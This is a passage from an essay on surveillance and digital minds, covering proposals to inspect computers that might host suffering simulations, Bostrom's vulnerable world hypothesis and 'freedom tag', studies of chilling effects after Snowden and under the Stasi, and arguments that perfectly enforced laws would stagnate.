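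Bostrom and Shulman would apply the same reasoning to hardware. They say society has to be able to govern what happens on any computer that could house digital minds, including privately owned ones, and may need something like child protection services. To limit the intrusion, they suggest a digital inspector that would have full access to the computer, report whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be public so that everyone could check how it worked. They propose all this "very tentatively" and think it would be premature to call for government regulation now.

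Child protection is a better comparison than campaign finance. Spending limits restrict a legitimate activity because too much of it drowns out other people, but torturing an inner person isn't legitimate in any amount. The comparison with child protection also suggests a limit. Social workers usually need some sign of abuse before they enter a home, whereas the inspector would read everything first and forget most of it later. If the AI is conscious, it may also have a right to mental integrity, and its ordinary thoughts would then deserve as much privacy as the safety of anyone inside it allows.

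The argument would also apply to a human who connected her brain to a computer and could then imagine people vividly enough to harm them. She would have no better claim to privacy than the AI. So people's nearly unlimited freedom to imagine what they like depends partly on how little a human brain can simulate.

### Access, Monitor, Prevent

*Digital suffering* (Saad and Bradley, 2022) proposes a rule called Access, Monitor, Prevent for people who build digital minds. Under Access, developers may create an advanced digital system only if they can know what its experiences would be like. A system passes only if someone could in principle turn it into a normal human being by small steps, without changing how it functions at any stage.

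This tells developers something about the system's experience because of the "dancing qualia" argument, which the philosopher David Chalmers devised. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.)

1. You look at a red apple while scientists gradually replace your neurons with silicon chips that do the same jobs, until your whole brain is silicon.
2. Suppose that the silicon brain has a very different experience, and sees the apple as green. Then somewhere along the way there must be two brains that differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences.
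3. The scientists could install both versions of that tenth in one brain and switch back and forth between them, so that the colour of the apple danced before your eyes.
4. Both versions do the same job, so you would go on saying that nothing had changed.
5. It is implausible that a rational person could miss such a change. So the silicon brain's experience can't be very different from yours.

Saad and Bradley conclude that if the silicon brain is conscious, its experience is similar to a human's. This is enough for their purpose, because a brain with no experience doesn't suffer. Developers would then monitor the system for the patterns that accompany suffering in humans and prevent it from entering those states, perhaps by controlling what it encounters. They couldn't remove the part that produces pain, because the conclusion depends on the system being connected to a normal human by small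 steps that preserve functioning.

A critic can object to the last step of the argument because the scientists chose chips that would keep your reports the same, so you would say the same thing whether or not the colours danced. Saad and Bradley reply that if such badly mistaken creatures were possible, it would be a lucky coincidence that evolution had produced rational people like us instead. But evolution could only produce brains made of living cells. If consciousness depends on something about those cells, it was no coincidence that we turned out rational, and the silicon brain might be mistaken where we are not. The argument therefore gives some reason to expect similar experience, but doesn't guarantee it.

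The rule is also very restrictive. A system built by machine learning, the method behind today's leading AI, would almost certainly fail the test because it is organised so differently from a brain. The best candidate for passing is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and reproducing its workings on a computer, but nobody can yet do this for a human brain. A government that applied the rule strictly in 2026 might have to forbid most advanced AI without having shown that any of it suffers.

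Saad and Bradley discuss several ways to relax the rule. It might require developers to match human functioning only roughly, or let them make small improvements, such as 1 per cent more memory, and use each improved system as the starting point for the next. These changes would make the rule more practical but could weaken the assurance that nobody was suffering. Saad and Bradley also discuss altering a system's attitudes so that its pain no longer amounts to suffering. They admit that this raises a serious worry about "digital brain washing", which is close to what a right of mental integrity forbids.

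Their rule also relies on builders wanting to avoid suffering. A sadist might choose brain emulation because it offers the best chance of a real victim.

### A 1 per cent chance of a thousand victims

Suppose a company fills a horror game with 1,000 simulated people, each with a 1 per cent chance of being conscious. The expected number of victims is 1,000 × 0.01, or ten. But two very different situations can have the same average.

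If each character's consciousness depends on separate facts about that character, there will almost certainly be some victims among the 1,000 characters, usually between four and sixteen. But the characters probably all run on the same kind of program, and the uncertainty is about whether that kind of program can be conscious at all. In that case, either all of them are conscious or none of them is.

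| | Separate uncertainty | Shared uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Expected victims | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no victims | about 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of 1,000 victims | practically zero | 1% |

Someone who goes by the expected number of victims should treat both cases like a game that is certain to torture ten people. Someone who is especially averse to very bad outcomes should find the shared case worse. If she measures badness by the square of the number of victims, for example, the expected badness is 10,000 in the shared case and about 110 in the separate case.

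Someone who ignores small probabilities may reach the opposite conclusion. If he disregards anything less likely than 2 per cent, he will allow the game when the uncertainty is shared, but not when it is separate, because then somebody will almost certainly suffer. Allowing it in the shared case is hard to defend when the unlikely outcome is a thousand people in torment. Someone who considers only the worst possible outcome would forbid the game in both cases, but might also have to forbid spreadsheets, because nobody can prove that a spreadsheet feels nothing. That rule would be usable only if it required some minimum evidence of feeling.

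We can also consider the risk from each character's point of view. If he is conscious, he is being tortured for someone else's amusement, and he can reasonably make the same complaint in both cases, that the company knew this might happen.

People who agree about risk may still disagree about how much suffering a good result can justify. Sotala and Gloor (2017) explain in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that classical utilitarians might accept vast suffering if it were unavoidable in producing even more happiness. On other views, nothing can make up for torture. Hardly anyone would think a horror game justifies torturing ten people, but people who hold these different views would disagree about a simulated drug trial that did the same and might save fifty real patients.

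Bostrom defends precaution with a story about two pest exterminators who have sealed a building. One hears what may be knocking from inside. The other asks if it could be the wind and, when the first can't rule that out, proposes to start fumigating. This is plainly reckless. But knocking is evidence of a person because it rarely comes from empty buildings, whereas a chatbot trained on human writing may say that it is in pain whether or not it feels anything. So the story is a better argument for precautions with simulations that reproduce the workings of a brain than for precautions with every program that claims to suffer.

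Precautions needn't be burdensome. Researchers who experiment on animals follow the "three Rs": they replace animals with other methods where they can, reduce the number they use, and refine their procedures to cause less distress. In Britain, every project on living vertebrates or cephalopods, such as octopuses, also needs a licence, which requires weighing the project's harms against its benefits. Bostrom suggests that something like the three Rs might guide research on some digital creatures. A government could adopt such rules for detailed simulations of people without deciding whether they are conscious, and could ban cruelty to them for entertainment with little burden on anyone. It should also fund research into whether they are conscious, because if the same uncertainty applies to all 1,000 characters, one discovery could resolve it for them and every later copy.

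A 1 per cent chance that the simulator hurt someone would not be enough to convict him of torture. But if the law made it a crime to hurt a conscious simulation, he might be guilty of an attempt. Suppose he runs the program because he believes the simulated neighbour feels the poison. He may be like the man with the dud bomb, or like Jean-Claude with his needle and doll. The answer depends partly on whether a computer can feel anything, and the judge wouldn't know that.

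## What it costs to watch everyone

A government that wanted to rescue a tortured simulation or stop a hidden plot would first have to find it. If there were no outward sign of either, officials would have to search everywhere, which would mean watching millions of people who had done nothing wrong. The best-known argument for such surveillance is about preventing mass murder. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody could un-invent it.

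### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery.

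Szilard might have asked other physicists not to publish, but to convince them he would have had to explain why, which would have spread the secret. The American government might have closed every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would have tried to guess why, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes, and executed people on the spot for keeping the materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario, because in the pessimistic one law and order collapse.

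The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when the stakes are high. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

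He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the penalty. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. Censorship would fail once students could work out the method for themselves, so the government would have to catch each of these people before they finished the weapon.

### The freedom tag

Bostrom describes a system that could do this, called the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "freedom officer", who may ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate parts of the body and can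 hide faces until an investigation needs them. Both people and machines monitor the officers.

Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1 per cent of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. He thinks the system might well pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

The tag records behaviour, so it might catch a man stirring poison into a cup but not a man who had only decided to. It would also show everything people typed and everything on their screens, but not what a computer was calculating. A sadist could therefore torture a simulated neighbour as long as he didn't display the result. To prevent this, a government would have to inspect the computers too.

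Bostrom argues that governments may not be able to wait for a black ball to appear before building such a drastic system, because construction would take many years and the warning might last only hours or days. A laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain the next week how to use it for mass destruction. Governments might therefore build the system in advance and keep it on standby. Bostrom admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", and he quotes a warning that such a system would be difficult to dismantle and dangerous in the wrong hands. But he also suggests that building it carefully in calm times might prevent a more dangerous project in a crisis.

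### How far the argument goes

Bostrom names several other dangers. Despots could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion. An intolerant majority could impose its views on people with unusual lives or unpopular beliefs, who can now stay anonymous. People who thought that everything they did was recorded might become "guarded and blandly conventional". He says little about how to weigh these dangers and offers no overall verdict.

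Some of his critics overlook this. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends him by pointing out that he calls mass surveillance necessary only if a biological technology is so powerful that one malicious use could kill billions of people. That is a fair account of what he wrote, but even this narrow claim is open to doubt. Good vaccines and protective equipment might contain an engineered pandemic without mass surveillance, though it is much harder to imagine what would protect a city from a nuclear explosion.

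The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. Many people in the technology industry say small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs and computers, but he has not seen data showing that trend for any of them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the danger is already rising, but a weaker one to Bostrom, because a single discovery could create the danger without any earlier trend. Hanson also warns that policies designed for extreme cases may turn out badly, just as lawyers say bad cases make bad law. This objection is more serious because people would have to live with the system for decades even if no black ball ever appeared.

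Bostrom himself suggests some narrower precautions. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a synthesis machine. Certain laboratories could run background checks on their staff. These measures would affect thousands of people who have chosen dangerous work rather than billions of others, and they could succeed as long as the weapon required rare skills or equipment. The case for watching everyone depends on the weapon's ingredients being widely available, like glass and batteries.

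His argument also supports stopping only acts that almost everyone condemns, such as those that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose. The argument gives no reason to look for cruel daydreams, obscene drawings or minor thefts, though the tag would record the drawings and thefts anyway.

If the alternative really were 8,000 people with nuclear bombs, most people would probably put on the tag. It would still harm them in at least four ways. The watching would intrude on them even if nothing came of it, and it might frighten them out of lawful thought and reading. The people in charge might abuse what they learned. The system would also make mistakes.

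The intrusion is the hardest of these drawbacks to measure, because it may leave no trace. In Director's example, a neighbour who secretly watches a woman shower wrongs her even if she never finds out. Bostrom's software would blur her body, but it would still record her crying in the kitchen or practising an apology. Wallace-Wolf's point that people need to think by themselves before they think with others also applies, because many people think by muttering, scribbling and crossing things out. With the tag on, they could keep a thought private only by not saying it or writing it down.

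### Reading after Snowden

Researchers have had more success measuring how much surveillance discourages people from reading. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme for collecting data from internet companies. The surveillance had begun years earlier, but most people learned of it only then, so researchers could compare their behaviour before and after the news.

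In 2016 the legal scholar Jonathon Penney reported that views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, fell at once by over 30 per cent after Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance in June 2013. Penney took the subjects from a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. His data covered more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. To measure the drop, he fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, then calculated the gap between them.

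Views of the article on Hamas jumped during the fighting in Gaza in November 2012 and July 2014, which gave Penney a good reason to leave it out. Without it, views immediately dropped by just under 25 per cent and the trend reversed, from a rise of about 41,000 views a month to a fall of about 26,000. With it included, the trend did not change significantly. A finding of lasting damage that depends on excluding one article out of 48 is still rather fragile.

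Wikipedia as a whole also lost readers that June. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) adds that Penney's article counts included only desktop views, at a time when readers were moving to phones. His figures for the whole encyclopedia covered every platform, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Articles about domestic security agencies are a better comparison, because they should have lost desktop readers in the same way but few people would be afraid to read them. Penney compared these with the 30 terrorism articles that raised the most privacy concerns. He also recalculated the results to allow for the fact that each month's figure tends to resemble the previous month's.

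| Wikipedia articles | Drop in June 2013 | Drop after the recalculation |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism, most sensitive | 26% | 25% |
| Domestic security | 19% (not statistically significant) | 7% (not statistically significant) |
| All English Wikipedia | 15% | not given |

Both methods show that the terrorism articles lost more readers, but the difference is 7 percentage points by one and 18 by the other. Fear may not explain all of the difference. The Boston Marathon bombing killed three people in April 2013, so interest in terrorism may have been unusually high that spring and about to fall. News about Snowden may also have distracted people from the subject.

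Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer was 2.62, a little below the midpoint. This suggests monitoring would deter some readers but not most.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches over the same period. According to The Living Library, they used 282 search terms in eleven countries, and independent raters judged how sensitive each term was. In Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker reports that Americans searched around 5 per cent less for terms that raters thought could get someone into trouble with the government. In ten countries that trade heavily with the United States, people also searched less for personally sensitive terms such as "eating disorder". If the disclosures caused this fall,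 surveillance can discourage people from seeking help with problems unrelated to counter-terrorism.

Another study, Sören Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, followed American web users from May 2013 to January 2014 and found that they hardly reacted to the disclosures. In the week after the disclosures, the share of people searching for "privacy" on Bing rose by at most 0.003 percentage points. When Prince George was born that July, the share searching for the royal baby rose by 1.5 points in a day. Use of Tor, which conceals what people do online, grew by up to 10 per cent, but only for about three weeks.

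This doesn't refute Penney, because Preibusch measured whether people protected themselves, not whether they avoided certain subjects. Avoiding an article takes no effort, while using Tor means installing software and putting up with slower browsing. Most people may have carried on as before while a minority read less.

These studies all measured reactions to news that people could put out of their minds by the autumn, whereas nobody could forget a camera around her neck. In *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), Marthews and Tucker discuss why people might worry less about mass digital surveillance than about a police car at the side of the road. The car suggests that the police are interested in this particular driver, while mass surveillance is general. A freedom officer who spoke to someone through her tag would be more like the police car, so the tag would probably deter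 people more at first than the news did in 2013. The studies can't show how a tag would affect someone who had worn one since childhood. She might hardly notice it, or she might never have learned to think freely.

### Informers in East Germany

Evidence about longer surveillance comes from East Germany, where the Stasi, the secret police, recruited ordinary people to inform on those around them. Simply comparing places with many and few informers could mislead, because the Stasi may have used more of them where people already distrusted the authorities. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2020) tries to avoid this problem by comparing areas on either side of administrative borders. It combines this with instrumental variables, a statistical method used here to isolate differences in spying that came from how the Stasi organised itself, not from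 what local people were like.

Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch found that in places with more informers, people still trusted one another and public institutions less after Germany reunified in 1990. Incomes and self-employment were also lower there, and people were more exposed to unemployment. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), they also reported larger population losses and fewer patents per head. They have deposited their replication files, which should help others check the results.

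These findings count against Bostrom's hope that better monitoring would foster trust, but how much depends on why people stopped trusting each other. The informers were colleagues, neighbours and sometimes spouses, and from 1992 East Germans could read their own files and find out who had betrayed them. If those betrayals caused the distrust, monitoring by camera might not have the same effect. The Stasi also used what it learned to ruin careers and imprison people, and the study can't separate the effect of those punishments from the effect of being watched.

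The study also compares heavier with lighter spying in the same dictatorship, so it doesn't show how either compares with no spying. Marthews and Tucker point out that even East Germany kept files on only a little over a third of its people. If everyone wore a tag, researchers would have no less-watched population for comparison and might never learn what harm the tag had done.

### Abuse and mistakes

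People with access to private information sometimes use it for themselves. Valle used a restricted police database to look up a woman he had discussed kidnapping. In September 2013, the NSA's inspector general told a senator that staff had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems in 12 confirmed cases since 2003, sometimes to spy on partners or lovers. That is a small number for a large agency, but several cases came to light only because the employee confessed.

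Officials can also abuse information as a matter of policy. In 1963 Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, let the FBI tap Martin Luther King's telephones because it suspected one of his advisers of communist ties. The FBI also bugged King's hotel rooms, and in 1964 it sent him recordings of his private life with an anonymous letter, which he took as an attempt to make him kill himself. Agents had to plant those microphones one room at a time, but under Bostrom's system everyone would already be wearing one.

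Bostrom suggests "structured transparency" as a safeguard. Several independent bodies would have to agree before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information he legitimately needed. These limits would probably stop a jealous officer from following his wife, but they would help less against a campaign that all the bodies supported.

False alarms would do less harm than under a system of detention, because the first response is a question through the tag. But a system that caught 99.9 per cent of 8,000 bombers would still miss eight, and each might destroy a city. Bostrom expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

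### A machine that reports only grave threats

Much of the harm described so far comes from people looking at other people, so removing the human watchers might help. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig imagined a government program that copies itself onto people's computers and searches for one secret document. If the program finds the document, it reports it to the authorities; otherwise it deletes itself without the owner noticing.

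Lessig thought the American Constitution didn't clearly settle whether the government could use such a program, because the answer depends on why people have a right against unreasonable searches. If the right is meant to spare people disruption, the program doesn't violate it, because it disrupts nobody. If the right is meant to protect their dignity or limit the state's power, the program may violate it.

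The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *United States v. Place* (1983), where it said that letting a trained dog sniff a traveller's luggage was not a search, since the sniff reveals only whether the bag contains drugs. But in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), it held that pointing a heat sensor at a house was a search, partly because the sensor might show innocent details such as when someone takes a bath. A machine that read everything and reported only bombs would reveal as little to the police as the dog does, but it would have to take in far more information than the heat sensor.

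According to one view, surveillance invades your privacy only if the police find out something about you. The American judge Richard Posner argued in 2005 that a computer can't invade anyone's privacy merely by collecting and sorting data, because it isn't sentient. He thought that computer sifting even protects privacy, since it keeps officers from seeing most of the data. The philosopher Kevin Macnish reached a similar conclusion in 2018. Suppose you leave your diary in a café and return to find that a stranger has it on his table but hasn't opened it. Macnish argues that you would be relieved, because you had lost control of the diary but not your privacy. He still thinks the loss of control matters, since the stranger could have read it.

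The opposing view is that people lose something as soon as they are exposed to the power, even if no one uses it. This is the idea of domination that Sparrow applied to the God Machine. Someone who could change the machine's instructions has power over everyone it reads, and those people depend on his goodwill. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* makes a different objection to automated surveillance, arguing that the algorithms themselves are watching, since everything they filter receives some scrutiny.

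Macnish seems right that the diary's owner should feel relieved, but she would feel much less relieved if the stranger promised not to read the diary but took it home. A machine that stores its recordings is like the stranger who keeps the diary. Bostrom's tag is such a machine, because it uploads video that investigators may want later. A machine that checks for bombs and keeps nothing is like the stranger who hands the diary back. The digital inspector that Bostrom and Shulman propose for computers is closer to this kind, because it would not retain what it had read.

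Posner's view is also hard to believe if the governing system is itself a machine. It implies that the system would have complete information about the people it ruled and act on it, yet leave their privacy intact because no human being had looked. His argument works for a filter that passes a few messages to human officials, but not for a machine that makes the decisions.

Even a simple filter would not remove the other harms. In 2013 few Wikipedia readers had reason to think an official had personally looked at their reading, yet some seem to have stayed away. Readers would have less to fear from a filter if they knew exactly what it reported and could check this themselves. Nielsen (2023), responding to Bostrom, raises the possibility of "provably beneficial surveillance". A proof might show that a program reports only what its rules specify, but it couldn't guarantee that nobody would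 change the rules. Publishing the rules would also help plotters avoid detection. This would be a serious problem if the filter looked for suspicious conversations, but a minor one if it looked for a step they couldn't avoid in building the bomb.

A filter couldn't do all the watching, because people would have to check the doubtful cases, as OpenAI's staff do when its software flags a conversation. If the software wrongly flagged each of eight billion people once a year, officers would look in on about 22 million innocent scenes a day. An ordinary person could expect a stranger to see and hear them through their own tag about once a year, at a moment they couldn't choose.

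A filter that kept no recordings would do most to prevent petty abuse. An officer couldn't use it to follow his wife, and there would have been no tape to send King. But whoever controlled the list of grave threats could add political meetings to it, and the filter would then report every one.

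## Stagnation and lost exploration

A list of grave threats might be wrong from the start, even if officials never add political meetings to it. In 1600 most European lawyers would have put witchcraft near the top. They believed that witches killed children and ruined harvests, and between about 1450 and 1750 courts executed some 40,000 to 50,000 people for witchcraft. Suppose a governing system had instead stopped every curse before anyone could finish it. This would have saved the lives of the supposed witches, but no one would ever have seen a curse fail, and parents might have gone on crediting the system with keeping their children alive.

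### Mill's argument from fallibility

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people should expect to make mistakes about what to forbid, and should keep the means of discovering those mistakes.

1. Whoever decides what to forbid may be wrong, however sure they feel.
2. People discover their mistakes through discussion and experience.
3. Silencing an opinion removes the discussion, and making a way of life impossible removes the experience.
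4. So a government that does either may keep people from discovering its mistakes.
5. It should therefore let people say what they think and live as they like, unless they harm others.

Mill thought people needed both discussion and experience, because facts usually need interpretation. He wanted people to be free to try "experiments in living", such as an unusual religion or household, so that others could see the results. Many would turn out badly, but he feared that without them even good customs would become habits nobody could defend.

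John Stuart Mill anticipated the objection that governments may also be wrong about taxes and wars, and still have to act. He answered that it is reasonable to act on a belief because it has survived every attempt to refute it, but not to stop people from trying to refute it. So a governing system could block poisonings on the best current evidence, as long as people could still argue about the ban and find out what they were losing because of it.

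James Fitzjames Stephen objected in 1873 that a government can suppress an opinion without claiming to be infallible, since it may only think the opinion is probably false and dangerous. He was right about ordinary suppression, which people can evade and the next government can undo. A government would need much more confidence to justify a ban that nobody could break or repeal.

The exception for harm in the last step makes the argument much weaker against a narrow system. Mill would have let the police stop a poisoner, and nobody needs to commit murder to learn that it is bad. But people also make mistakes about what is harmful. The witch-hunters thought they were protecting children. Today people disagree about whether a doctor who helps a dying patient end her life wrongs her gravely or does her a kindness, and they learn from countries that allow it. Bostrom's suggestion to block only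 what more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose would keep that question open, though in 1600 the same rule might have blocked witchcraft.

### Laws that nobody can break

A device that prevents people from breaking a law may also prevent the law from changing. In *Assessing Digital Preemption (and the Future of Law Enforcement?)* (2011), Danny Rosenthal considers this "stasis" objection to designing phones, cars and other products so that people can't use them illegally. Such products can enforce morals as well as safety. Apple had built the iPhone so that the company could remove applications from people's phones, and in early 2010 it used that power against sexually suggestive ones.

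The legal scholar Custers (2023) explains in *The right to break the law?* that people who suffer under an unfair rule tend to break it, which makes it more expensive to enforce and gives legislators a reason to reconsider it. Under perfect enforcement, legislators might never notice the unfairness, and the law could stagnate. In the 1970s and 1980s, many Western countries stopped prosecuting blasphemy, and a good number later repealed the offence. If a machine had silenced every blasphemer, there would have been no reason to let the law lapse.

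Custers compares lawbreaking to genetic variation. A species with more variation is more likely to include some animals that can cope when conditions change, and a legal system has more options when people sometimes deviate from its rules. He concedes that most deviations, like most mutations, do no good. The comparison is also loose because legislators can adopt an option that nobody has tried. They can reform property law, for example, without anyone breaking it first.

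Some people, though, can get a hearing only by breaking the law. Custers points out that under apartheid in South Africa and segregation in the United States, the procedures for changing the rules were as unfair as the rules themselves. Rich gives several American examples of crimes that helped change the law or public opinion. Civil-rights protesters staged sit-ins that prosecutors treated as trespass. Mildred and Richard Loving brought down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage by appealing their convictions for breaking it.

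Inventors, too, sometimes depend on people doing things that are illegal or might turn out to be. Film studios sued Sony in 1976 because its Betamax recorder let people copy television programmes at home. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that recording a programme to watch later was lawful. By then millions of households had a recorder, and the studios were beginning to earn money from selling films on tape. If a regulator had made the machine refuse to copy anything that might be illegal to copy, the judges would have had to guess how people would use it.

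### A couple in Minneapolis

In May 1970 Jack Baker and Michael McConnell applied for a marriage licence in Minneapolis. Sex between men was then a crime in Minnesota and almost every other state, so they were asking the county to recognise a relationship that involved breaking the law. The clerk refused. The Minnesota Supreme Court sided with him in 1971, and the US Supreme Court dismissed the couple's appeal a year later in a single sentence.

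Rich fears that a law nobody can break may never be challenged in court. That fear is partly misplaced, since the couple sued even though the clerk had blocked their marriage. But such cases were hard to win while so few people knew any gay couples. In 1986 the Supreme Court upheld Georgia's law against sodomy by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell, who cast the deciding vote, had told one of his law clerks that he had never met a homosexual. The law clerk was gay and had not told him. Powell said four years later that he had probably made a mistake.

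Meanwhile gay couples went on breaking the law, and more of them did so openly. In 1998 the police arrested John Lawrence and Tyron Garner in Lawrence's Houston apartment, and in 2003 their appeal led the Supreme Court to strike down the remaining sodomy laws. In a March 2013 Pew Research Center survey of 1,501 American adults, one in seven said they had changed their minds and now supported same-sex marriage. About a third of those said it was because they knew someone who was gay. Minnesota legalised same-sex marriage that May.

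In *We Should All Have Something To Hide*, the cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike (2013) asks how a state could have decided to permit same-sex marriage if the police had caught every offender since the 1850s and nobody had ever seen a same-sex relationship. He argues that talk can't replace experience, because people mostly want things they already know. He overstates the case a little, since two men can love each other without breaking a sodomy law. But under perfect enforcement, they could hardly have shared a home for years as an ordinary couple whom the neighbours got used to.

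Argument can still change the law. Illinois legalised private sex between consenting adults in 1961 as part of a general revision of its criminal code, long before most people there knew an openly gay couple. The Model Penal Code's drafters had argued that such conduct was none of the law's business, and the legislature went along with them.

Schneier (2013) recommended Marlinspike's essay in *The Value of Breaking the Law*, and his readers raised two further objections. One was that people can try a forbidden thing somewhere else. For example, the Netherlands opened marriage to same-sex couples in 2001, and Americans could see that Dutch society survived. But this requires a place with different laws, and a world government would leave one only if it chose to.

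The other reader argued that lax enforcement protects bad laws. Drivers put up with absurdly low speed limits because they can ignore them, and if everyone got a ticket every time they sped, they would soon demand higher limits. That is probably right about drivers, who are most of the electorate. A small and unpopular group can't count on strict enforcement to change the law. If the police had jailed every gay man in Minnesota in 1970, the voters might have been content to leave them in jail.

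Marlinspike imagines a state that punishes every offence. A protester is better off there than in a state that blocks every offence. Martin Luther King wrote from his cell in Birmingham in 1963 that someone who breaks an unjust law should do it openly and accept the penalty. He wanted other people to see the penalty. If the doors of a segregated café wouldn't open for black customers, there would be no arrest to photograph and no trial to report. Blocking the protester is kinder than imprisoning him and doesn't interfere with his thoughts, but it deprives him of one of his best arguments.

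### Murders that nobody commits

People also learn from wrongs they only imagine. In *A Modest Proposal* (1729), Jonathan Swift recommended that the Irish poor sell their babies as food, with a price and recipes, to shame landlords who were already letting the babies starve. Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita* shows readers how a child abuser justifies his abuse to himself and others. A reader who notices that he has charmed her may be harder to fool afterwards.

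Moral philosophers often use imagined killings as examples. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up a healthy visitor for his organs. Almost everyone says the surgeon must not do this, yet many of the same people would turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. The number of deaths therefore can't be all that matters to them, and they couldn't have learned this by imagining only permissible operations.

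Defenders need to imagine attacks in much greater detail. In June 2001, former American officials simulated a smallpox attack at Andrews Air Force Base in an exercise called Dark Winter. The country had about 12 million usable doses of vaccine. As the imaginary epidemic spread from state to state, the players ran short of vaccine and found they had no good plan for deciding who should go without. That autumn, after somebody sent anthrax through the post, the government ordered enough new smallpox vaccine for most of the population.

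A governing system that judged people by the content of their thoughts would have trouble with all of these cases. The officials' exercise at Andrews included a pathogen, targets and a date, and similar details misled the investigators who sorted Gilberto Valle's chats. A system that judged people by their intentions would do better, if it could read them, because neither Swift nor the officials meant to hurt anyone.

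But some rehearsals are dangerous even when everyone means well. In 2011 a team in Rotterdam led by Ron Fouchier announced that it had altered bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. The researchers wanted to know which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics pointed out that the virus might escape and that the published method might help a murderer. A government could reasonably stop this kind of rehearsal, or confine it to a few secure laboratories, without restricting novels or thought experiments.

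The designers of a system that blocked every serious crime would have to let somebody try to commit crimes under it as a rehearsal, and learn from the ones that worked. Companies pay specialists to break into their computers and buildings because people who design a lock are bad at seeing how to beat it. The system's designers would have the same weakness.

### What repression has cost

Historians can't observe the discoveries that repression prevented, but economists have tried to estimate its effects. Mauricio Drelichman, Jordi Vidal-Robert and Hans-Joachim Voth reported in 2021 on 67,521 trials that the Spanish Inquisition held between 1480 and 1820. They measured persecution in each municipality by how often the Inquisition had been active there, and estimated today's incomes partly from satellite images of lights at night. Places that suffered more persecution are now poorer and less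 educated, and people there trust one another less. They estimate that Spain's output would be about 4 per cent higher if there had been no Inquisition.

Inquisitors might have concentrated on places that were going to do badly anyway, but the association remained after the economists adjusted for signs of earlier wealth and religiosity. The Inquisition was also funded partly by confiscated property, which gave it a reason to prefer rich victims. Still, two hundred years separate the last of these trials from the satellite images, and no adjustment can account for everything that happened in between.

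Fabio Blasutto and David de la Croix looked more directly at ideas. Among members of Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, they compared authors whose books the Catholic Church banned with authors it left alone. At first the banned authors were the better scholars, judging by their publications. The gap then shrank, and the Church banned fewer books. Blasutto and de la Croix fitted a model to these facts, in which scholars choose between safe and risky subjects, and concluded that censorship lowered the average scholar's output by 30 per cent on a logarithmic measure. About half of the fall came because readers couldn't get the books, and half because talented people moved to safe subjects.

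The 30 per cent figure depends on the model's assumptions about how ideas spread. The shift towards safe subjects is more troubling for anyone who runs a system of prevention, because they may find less and less to ban and conclude that people have stopped making mistakes.

In China, repression helped some inventors. Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman (2023) combined about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with records of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest. Governments bought more facial-recognition technology after local unrest. Fine weather normally brings protesters out, but it did so less where governments had bought more of the technology. The companies that won these contracts produced about 49 per cent more software over the next two years, some of it for private customers, and became more likely to export.

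So a repressive government isn't necessarily technologically backward, at least where it is a generous customer. But the study measured software, and police wouldn't be expected to suppress better cameras. It didn't count the histories and political proposals that people decided not to write. The Italian and Chinese findings are compatible, since in both places talented people had good reason to work on what the authorities approved of.

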